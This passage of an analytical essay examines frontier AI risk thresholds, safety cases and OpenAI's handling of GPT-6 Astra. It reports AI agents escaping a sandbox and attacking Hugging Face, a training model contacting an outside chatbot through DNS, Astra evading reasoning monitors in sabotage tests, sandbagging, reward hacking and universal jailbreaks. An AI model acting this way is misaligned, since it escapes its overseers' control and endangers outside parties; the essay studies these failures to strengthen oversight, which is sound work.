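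Because every model in a band gets the same safeguards, those safeguards fit some of the models poorly. Suppose again that the ceiling *T* is 1, and that one band runs from *U* = 10 to *U* = 100. If the company designs the safeguards for the most dangerous model in the band, they must remove 99% of the harm, and a model at the bottom gets 99% protection when 90% would do. If the company designs them for the bottom, a model near the top leaves a residual risk of almost 10. In general, the worst overshoot equals the ratio of the band's top to its bottom. Splitting a band that runs from 10 to 1,000 into two bands at 100 lowers that ratio from 100 to 10. But an assessor whose estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten can't reliably place a model in a band narrower than that, so adding thresholds stops helping fairly soon.

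Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so a model that barely reaches it falls under the same rule as one that goes far beyond it.

When a model is near a threshold, a modest difference in test results can greatly change which safeguards it needs, as when Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 but not its sibling Sonnet 4. The difference matters less if the model already needs those safeguards for other reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. That was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement. But crossing the threshold would not have added any required safeguards, because High capability in that category requires only a High standard of security, which Astra already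 needed because of its cyber abilities.

### What three companies' thresholds require

The table below draws on OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the latest known version, and on a July 2026 comparison of company thresholds by Anterola and colleagues. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI was still rating new models High and Critical in November. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may have amended their frameworks since July.

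| Framework | Threshold | Safeguards it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating known threats | High-standard security; High-standard protection against misuse before external deployment |
| OpenAI, High: cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | As for biology, plus High-standard protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment |
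| OpenAI, High: AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI, Critical: all three | The model opens a new route to severe harm, such as novel pathogens, autonomous attacks on many hardened systems, or fully automated AI research | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
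| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025): cybersecurity | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Stronger safety, security or governance measures |
| Anthropic, earlier policy: weapons of mass destruction | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | AI Safety Level 3 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: cybersecurity | Not settled | Not settled |
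| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026): cybersecurity | None | None; testing continues |

OpenAI's High rules list the required safeguards, but its Critical rule only obliges the company to stop until someone has written such a list. This is a strong default, since a failure to plan doesn't allow OpenAI to carry on. However, it leaves the safeguards undefined at the level where they matter most, and OpenAI has to define them when a model is already finished or nearly finished.

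Cybersecurity is the only one of OpenAI's three categories in which High capability triggers safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. A critic of the April 2025 version worried in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the cyber threshold might be in the wrong place. If it is too high, a model that is dangerous to its own developer could spread through the company before the framework requires any protection against misalignment. The critic also objected that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

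A company can also set thresholds without attaching fixed safeguards to them, as Google DeepMind did in its first framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took a similar approach to cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues recount that it named worrying abilities, such as discovering new chains of software flaws, but that Anthropic admitted neither the exact threshold nor the required safeguards were clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities, but no test result commits it to any specific action.

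In Version 3.0, besides changing the cyber category, Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Risk Reports, like the one whose eight claims appear above, and plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It also withdrew its earlier pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. A written argument can include evidence that the old levels didn't account for, but it gives outsiders less basis for predicting how Anthropic will respond to a given test score.

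### Capability, expected harm and rate of progress

Most of OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. A company can test for a capability before release, and the result doesn't depend on who the customers are. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns expected harm, so it depends on how much damage the capability would add compared with a world without generative AI.

Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity without reaching Google DeepMind's. A model that can break into reasonably well-defended company networks on its own would meet OpenAI's threshold as soon as a convincing test showed this. For Google DeepMind's threshold, an assessor must also estimate how many additional severe attacks would succeed because of the model. If criminals can already break into more networks than they can exploit, and struggle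 mainly to collect and launder ransoms, the added harm could be small. OpenAI would then have to apply High-standard safeguards to a model that Google DeepMind could treat as below its threshold, and both companies would be following their own rules. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the model would not trigger any cyber safeguards.

A measure of expected harm can also identify dangerous models that a capability test misses. In the cybercrime estimate, a model that never completed the simulated network attack still added a great deal of harm through ordinary online crime. A ceiling on total expected harm would include all of this harm. OpenAI's High threshold might not, because a model can add it without automating a whole operation, and Google DeepMind's threshold covers only high-impact attacks.

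Expected harm is the better guide to where a threshold should go, but it is a poor trigger. If a company has to estimate attack volumes and losses to tell whether its own rule applies, it has too many chances to choose a convenient assumption. Anterola and colleagues use their model in roughly this way, to inform where capability thresholds should go and not to decide releases. They think common minimum thresholds for cybersecurity are feasible near OpenAI's High level, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe roughly the same harm there. They see no way yet to set common thresholds at OpenAI's Critical level, which has no equivalent at either of the other companies. They found too little evidence to derive a number for biological weapons.

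Thresholds based on the rate of progress suit dangers with no single victim or method of attack, such as AI self-improvement. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement in either of two ways. One is to be a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The other is to bring about a generation's worth of improvement, like the step between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), and to sustain that pace for several months.

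OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator. If a company needs three months of data to confirm that each generation now takes four weeks, it will have built about three more generations before the threshold takes effect. The safeguards chosen for the first might be inadequate for the third. A speed test can confirm that a company missed the earlier signs, but to act in time the company needs the capability test or some other early warning.

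### Acting before the tests are conclusive

A threshold calls for a verdict on which side a model falls, and tests often can't deliver one. Suppose an assessor gives probability *p* to the model having crossed. A safeguard costs *c* either way. If the model has crossed, the safeguard averts harm *h*, and if it hasn't, the safeguard averts nothing. The expected loss is *ph* without the safeguard and *c* with it, so the developer should act when

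*p > c/h*.

If a safeguard costs USD 50 million and would avert USD 5 billion of harm from a model above the risk threshold, it is worth installing when the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 1%. A developer who is 98% sure that the model is below the threshold should still install the safeguard, because the remaining 2% chance is higher than 1%.

This explains why companies word their triggers as "cannot rule out". The safeguard stays on until someone shows that the probability of danger is below *c/h*, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

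Showing that can be hard even when a model does badly on a test. Say the assessor starts at 20%. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability rises to about 44%. If it fails, the probability falls to

*0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7)* ≈ 1.8%.

That is a large drop, but not large enough to clear the model at a 1% trigger. To clear it, the test would have to miss fewer than about 2.8% of dangerous models instead of 5%. Tests that are deliberately easier than the real task miss few dangerous models, and their false alarms matter relatively little when the safeguard imposes little burden. A model that deliberately underperforms would raise the miss rate and invalidate the calculation. OpenAI plans to address this by finding ways to draw out the model's full ability, or by working from a cautious upper estimate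 of it.

The same reasoning gives different thresholds for different safeguards. Suppose the harm is still USD 5 billion, a filter costs USD 50 million and removes half of it, and withholding the model costs USD 1 billion and removes all of it. The filter is worth having once *p* exceeds 2%. Withholding costs USD 950 million more than the filter and prevents another USD 2.5 billion in harm, so it is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 38%. A developer that estimates *p* at 10% should therefore release the model with the filter. A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger should do something about it, but how much it does should still depend on how likely the danger is.

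Temporary precautions can have much lower triggers. If the USD 50 million is a yearly cost, keeping a safeguard on for 25 days of extra testing costs about USD 3.4 million. If the harm is a single irreversible event, such as the theft of a model's weights, the safeguard could prevent all of it during those 25 days, and the trigger falls to about 0.07%. If the harm builds up day by day, a shorter period reduces the cost and the benefit in proportion, so the trigger stays at 1%.

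The rule is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. A developer that counted only a tenth of the harm to other people would wait until the probability reached 10% instead of 1%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a probability with its decision, on Opus 4 and Astra respectively, so "cannot rule out" could have meant a half or one in a thousand. If the harm is large enough, *c/h* is so small that no test could push *p* below it. For example, a USD 50 million safeguard against a USD 500 billion harm is worthwhile at a probability of 0.01%. In such cases, the sensible course is to apply the safeguard to every capable model without debating the threshold.

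### GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical designation

OpenAI made both kinds of finding, "cannot rule out" and "has crossed", about the same model within a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

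OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet them, but work that did could continue, even though OpenAI's Critical rule might seem to require halting all work on Astra. This fits the framework if the new controls were the Critical standard, or if failing to rule out Critical does not count as reaching it. OpenAI did not say which reading it used.

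In the weeks that followed, OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which a different OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. It paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks after the incident, and held back larger runs of reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for longer. In mid-August, OpenAI still had many workloads to move to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It had also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. This monitoring applies the rule for uncertainty to a single process instead of a whole model. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff responsible have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity.

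On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The model had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours, according to the system card.

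Irregular, an outside company that tests models for cyber abilities, got a more mixed result. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successful attacks affected browsers, phones and cloud databases. But OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. To count as Critical on the first of OpenAI's two tests, a model must be able to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It takes judgement to decide whether a few successes in OpenAI's trials amount to "many", and which of the targets were hardened enough. OpenAI took the more cautious view, which makes sense if a mistaken designation would cause some delay and inconvenience and a missed one could do far more harm.

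The designation came with restrictions on users. OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that it considers higher risk get refusals on a broader range of requests. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions in both customers' and OpenAI's own tasks, and can stop a task partway through. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Astra models must also pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's staff can use them, and their use is then restricted for a period.

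OpenAI began the release on 3 September, two days after it designated the model Critical. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* described Critical as a threshold that had been theoretical until Astra. The earlier, less certain finding had set off the pauses, and most of them were over by the time of the release. OpenAI had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before the designation. When it made the formal designation, it also judged that the safeguards were good enough.

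### A shared threshold based on prediction

The thresholds so far all depend on someone having thought of the danger first. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general measure in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, then over *N* tokens

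*log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ*.

A lower score means better predictions, and 0 would mean perfect ones. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that OpenAI took its figures from parts of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table combines these figures with details from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

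| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model begins to resolve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, of a kind OpenAI can't predict |

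Pachocki's argument rests on the last row. He says that nobody could easily have foreseen which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A limit on perplexity would apply whether or not OpenAI tests for them. He also expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in pretraining, the first stage of training, as soon as 2027, and that monitoring is unlikely to improve as fast.

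He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. In a post of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea as part of OpenAI's call for shared safety standards. They proposed that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how easily people can detect what a model is doing and why. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. They also call for limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence even if developers solve alignment perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their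 understanding. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, under which adequate safeguards are always enough to proceed.

The focus on monitorability follows from OpenAI's findings about Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, monitoring written reasoning became a weaker safeguard as the model became more capable, and a condition on monitorability would stop developers from letting that decline continue indefinitely.

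Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki conceding four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different data for training and testing, so their scores aren't directly comparable, though he thinks they could find ways round this if they agreed to be open. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

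The last of these is the most serious, because a developer could stop just short of the agreed limit and keep making its model more dangerous through reinforcement learning. The large training run that OpenAI held back in August was a reinforcement learning run, so a limit based on perplexity alone might not have applied to it. The "other measurements" in the proposal would have to cover this gap, and Pachocki's critics and supporters have little basis for judging the proposal until he names them.

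It is hard to decide where to set a limit without knowing the lowest possible score. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.70. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, that removes 13% of the error that better training could still remove. If the lowest is 0.60, it removes 37.5%. Pachocki expects small gains near the lowest possible score to bring larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps between one limit and the next.

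Researchers elsewhere raised some of the same objections. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that people at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said the laboratories' scores can't be compared directly. Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date for adopting it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he left open what the monitoring milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it. Verification is especially difficult while OpenAI's scores come from private code that rivals and auditors can't use to repeat the test. Early press coverage of the proposal mentioned no other developer that had agreed to it.

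## How a safety case argues that the safeguards are enough

Although test results could provide much of the evidence that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, showing that its safeguards were enough for a release also required an argument from the results that the remaining risk was acceptable. A safety case sets out that argument in writing so that other people can look for its weak steps.

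### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer wants to establish, for example that expected harm from misuse stays below a stated ceiling. The argument breaks that claim into smaller and smaller claims until each is small enough to check. The evidence is the test results, expert judgements and records that support the smallest claims. The scope specifies the model, users and conditions the case covers.

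Scope matters because deployment ranges from access through an interface to publication of the weights, and a case that relies on filters at the interface no longer holds once the weights are public. The objective is to show that the system is "safe enough", which Buhl and colleagues use to mean that it does not pose unacceptable risk. A developer therefore has to set the risk ceiling that most frameworks leave undefined before its case can succeed or fail.

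Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, installed a filter and hired people to attack it. A checklist of these measures would be complete even if the filter barely worked. A test report would add that the attackers needed 40 hours on average to get past the filter. That may be enough to stop someone acting on a whim but not someone who has set aside a year, so a safety case also has to establish who the real attackers are, how long they persist and how much harm they could do. It must also give reasons to think that the hired attackers were at least as good as the real ones and faced the same filter. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra changed drastically when OpenAI switched off the outer filters, so a safety case that used results from the wrong configuration would have been badly wrong.

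### From red-team results to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a complete safety case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could give real help with some large-scale harm, so the developer cannot use the simplest kind of safety case, an inability case, which argues that a model could not do the damage even if it answered every request. The developer must show that the safeguards keep the expected increase in harm below a threshold *T*, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. It sets *T* by translating the risk levels in its safety framework into numbers. If the increase stays below *T*, the protected model should be no more dangerous than an unprotected model from a lower risk level.

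The calculation covers novices, meaning people who have little or no relevant experience and less than USD 30,000. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The case therefore needs a separate claim that the assistant adds no serious risk in any other way, such as by helping skilled groups. The developer relies on expert judgement to support this claim.

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, filters on questions and answers, identity checks, account bans and reports to the police. It also pays people who report new methods of getting around the safeguards, and updates the model and filters every 24 hours to block those methods.

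To measure how well the safeguards work, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask over a whole project. A red team, people the developer pays to attack its system, then tries to get useful answers. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give, and plots a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent. Bans would interrupt the testers and make the curves erratic, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a time penalty. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

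An "uplift model" turns these curves into an estimate of risk. In each situation the expected harm per year is

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful attempt. The function *f(t)* describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for one with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below *T*.

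Experts estimate *p(t)* for a novice with no assistant, and use capability tests to estimate it for a novice with an unprotected one. The red team's results then give the curve for the protected assistant. Suppose a novice with free access would make *r* requests at a rate of *Q* a day, and getting those requests past the safeguards takes an extra time *E(r)*. Then

*p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)*.

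The novice still reaches the same chance of success, but takes longer. In this model, safeguards reduce harm only because some people give up during the delay.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, each success does USD 1 billion of damage, and an attempt has a 2% chance of success if the novice finishes the project and no chance otherwise. With an assistant that has no safeguards, a novice needs 300 requests to finish the project and makes 10 a day, so it takes 30 days.

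| Situation | Days to finish | Novices who persist that long | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | USD 20 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40% | USD 800 million |
| Protected assistant | 120 | 5% | USD 100 million |
| Protected assistant, after testers find a faster way around the safeguards | 60 | 20% | USD 400 million |

The unprotected assistant adds USD 780 million a year to the harm that would happen anyway. If *T* is USD 100 million, the safeguards must remove at least 87% of that added harm. They remove about 90%, leaving an uplift of USD 80 million, so the developer can release the model. If the testers find the faster method first, the uplift is USD 380 million and the developer can't release the model.

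The answer depends heavily on how long novices would keep trying. If 40% of them would carry on for 120 days, the same safeguards would add the same delay but prevent no harm. Filter tests can't measure that percentage, so the imaginary developer surveys experts to estimate it.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some of them are false, but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One is that the assistant affects risk only through time. Another is that attempts are independent, which would be false if someone published a method for defeating the safeguards, because every attempt in progress would become easier at once. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right if the developer uses the model to find which inputs matter most. But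 if the estimate comes out slightly below *T*, as it does in the table, the uncertainty is far larger than the margin.

### Keeping the risk below the threshold after release

Many more people attack a model's safeguards after release than before, and some of them share what they find. The imaginary developer therefore commits to three policies. Under Policy 1, it tests the model and its safeguards before release and deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. Under Policy 2, the red team keeps looking for ways around the safeguards after release. Its members can spend months on this, and they also look for methods that other people have published or put up for sale. Under Policy 3, if the estimate is on course to exceed *T*, the developer has one month to lower it by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access to the assistant.

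To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone finds a universal jailbreak, a simple procedure that makes the assistant answer anything as if it had no safeguards. Novices still need time to finish their projects, so in the simulation the expected harm takes three months to pass the threshold *T*. A developer that reacts within one month therefore stays below it.

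The one-month limit starts when the developer identifies the problem. The risk passes *T* after three months and the repair can take one, so the developer has two months to discover the jailbreak. If a group keeps its method private for longer than that, the argument fails, however quickly the developer reacts. The case therefore depends as much on the continuing search under Policy 2 as on the repair.

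Both periods are illustrations, and Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave this as an open problem. The method also works poorly when there are many routes to the same kind of harm, as in cybercrime, because no set of test requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work, so that people who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

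The case is easier to criticise than the calculation when it is written out as a tree of claims. Only "expert assessment" supports several of the lowest claims. The evidence that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month is the developer's own policy promising to do so. A record of drills, or of past repairs and how long they took, would be much better evidence, and Clymer and colleagues recommend drills.

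Another claim is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of the evidence is that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to show this again for a model like Astra, which sometimes got past monitors when testers told it to. The safety case also sets aside rare misbehaviour, partly because the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own. That premise was reasonable for a chatbot, but by mid-2026 developers were training agents that could break into other companies' computers.

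### Hugging Face and the September pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The incident showed that the assumption that a sandbox would hold was wrong, but it did not test a written safety case, because OpenAI introduced those only later. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That suggests that a second safeguard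 could have stopped an attack that the first let through, provided someone acted on the alert. The replay is weaker evidence than a live test because OpenAI knew what had happened when it expanded the system, and agents might behave differently if they knew of the monitoring.

In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the incident and the early findings about Astra had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use internet-capable tools, and later let individual jobs resume after checking them. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing access rights.

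On 20 September a model in training still gained limited access to the internet, through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used DNS queries to contact an outside chatbot. This time the monitoring was running. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported. It was the second such pause in three months. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no connection to the internet.

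David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, resigned and published an essay about the company in The Atlantic. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he wrote that the monitoring system had alerted staff but had not automatically stopped the model, as it should have. A safety case that listed an automatic stop among its safeguards would have contained a false statement, and nobody would have known until the stop was needed.

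The possibility of a false premise can matter more than the risk that a case calculates. If *q* is the chance that an essential premise is false, then

*total risk = (1 − q) × (risk if the premises hold) + q × (risk if one fails)*.

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that one of its premises is false, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the safety case's figure. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would barely change that total. But if the developer added a safeguard that didn't depend on the doubtful premise, and it stopped 90% of the disasters that follow when the premise is false, the total risk would fall to about 1 in 90,000. What happened in July resembles the example with one safeguard, since nothing stopped the agents once they were outside the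 sandbox. In September, the monitoring worked even though the sandbox had failed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally that documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI could hardly be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

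The documentation has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the aim is to keep training from rewarding bad behaviour. A model sometimes learns to cheat the scoring of a training task instead of doing the task, so OpenAI wants people and AI agents to inspect the tasks and repair those that a model can exploit. It also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set limits on this that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning while still cheating, and monitors that read the reasoning would no longer be useful.

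For containment, OpenAI recommends strengthening both the sandboxes and the computer systems that host them. It says that developers should, after a safety analysis, keep attacking these defences with partly trained versions of the model, and should also attack every service the model could reach in training. It also recommends storing records of the agents' activity in a form nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

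The monitoring part calls for high recall, which means catching nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. High recall usually comes with many false alarms. Suppose a monitor reviews a million records, ten of which contain serious misbehaviour. If it catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, staff will get about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. With that many alerts, they can easily miss one or leave it for later. OpenAI therefore sets a time limit for priority alerts, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time (卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*).

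Pausing a run automatically when an alert goes unanswered is a good default because it protects against absent or overloaded staff. But on its own it would probably not have stopped the September model, because a person responded within three minutes and the run continued while the team investigated. To protect against slow decisions, a developer also needs a deadline for deciding, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, or monitors that can stop a job themselves.

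After the training team writes its case, another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately. The training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company must start a prepared plan for pausing all affected training. OpenAI was reportedly already putting these measures into practice and expecting to revise them over the following weeks. After a serious incident, the guidelines also call for an inquiry into how training produced the behaviour, partly by repeating the training with selected elements changed, and for publication of the findings.

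The plan for pausing deals with false premises, but it works only if the developer can tell which training runs depend on which premises. In the misuse example, the tree of claims makes that fairly easy. If identity checks turn out to be easy to evade, a reader can trace the effect from the penalty for bans to the estimated risk and then to the comparison with *T*. If the documents only listed precautions, staff would have to work this out during an incident.

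### Linking the case to the off switch

OpenAI researchers can run a job in which a model acts as an agent only if they link it to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Control Room, a system OpenAI announced on 9 November, can cut research jobs off from the models they use. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing output. Once somebody cancels a job, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests.

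The Insider reports that the model monitoring a training run can also order a stop without waiting for a person. This addresses the failure Robinson described. The 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. In September, about 18 minutes passed between the breach and the start of a human review, so faster detection and automatic decisions would save far more time than a faster switch.

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI explained why it relies on different safeguards as a model moves from research to release. During research, it can't yet count on the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates their work on virtual machines (simulated computers separate from the real one) and cuts off whole groups of computers from the internet. In tests that repeat what went wrong in July, teams of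 OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out or to contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

When employees start to use a model for practical work, OpenAI removes some of that isolation. According to IT Home, the model may need access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring for data leaks or attempts to get around restrictions. Public release widens the model's access again, for example to customers' computers through the coding agent Codex. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

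Evidence from one stage can therefore be nearly useless at the next. A thousand failed attempts to escape a sandbox are good evidence for the research stage, but they are no reason to trust a model that has permission to read the company's code. OpenAI needs new evidence about how the model uses the access it has been given. In November it engaged outside assessors to complement its safety cases. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will test several claims, including that training did not reward attempts to subvert safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

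### The objection from safety engineers

British nuclear engineers formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. In some industries, a regulator has to accept the safety case before operation can begin. AI researchers often cite this history as a reason to use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that the AI versions leave out much of what made the originals useful. They argue that success in other industries is no reason to expect success in AI if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques.

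Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is taken out of service. AI researchers have mostly written cases to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because its designers made many careful choices, and tests such as firing birds into it help confirm that those choices were sound. Feakins and colleagues say that AI safety cases rely too much on developers looking for problems at the end and finding none. They want developers to consider, before training, whether to change the training data so that a model learns less about weapons, or whether a new design would make its reasoning harder to read.

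Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers build the arguments. One example, about cyberattacks, attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it, even though a safety case is meant to provide that explanation. Other researchers proposed a separate safety case for pretraining, but Feakins and colleagues think splitting up a case this way hides how decisions at one stage create dangers at another.

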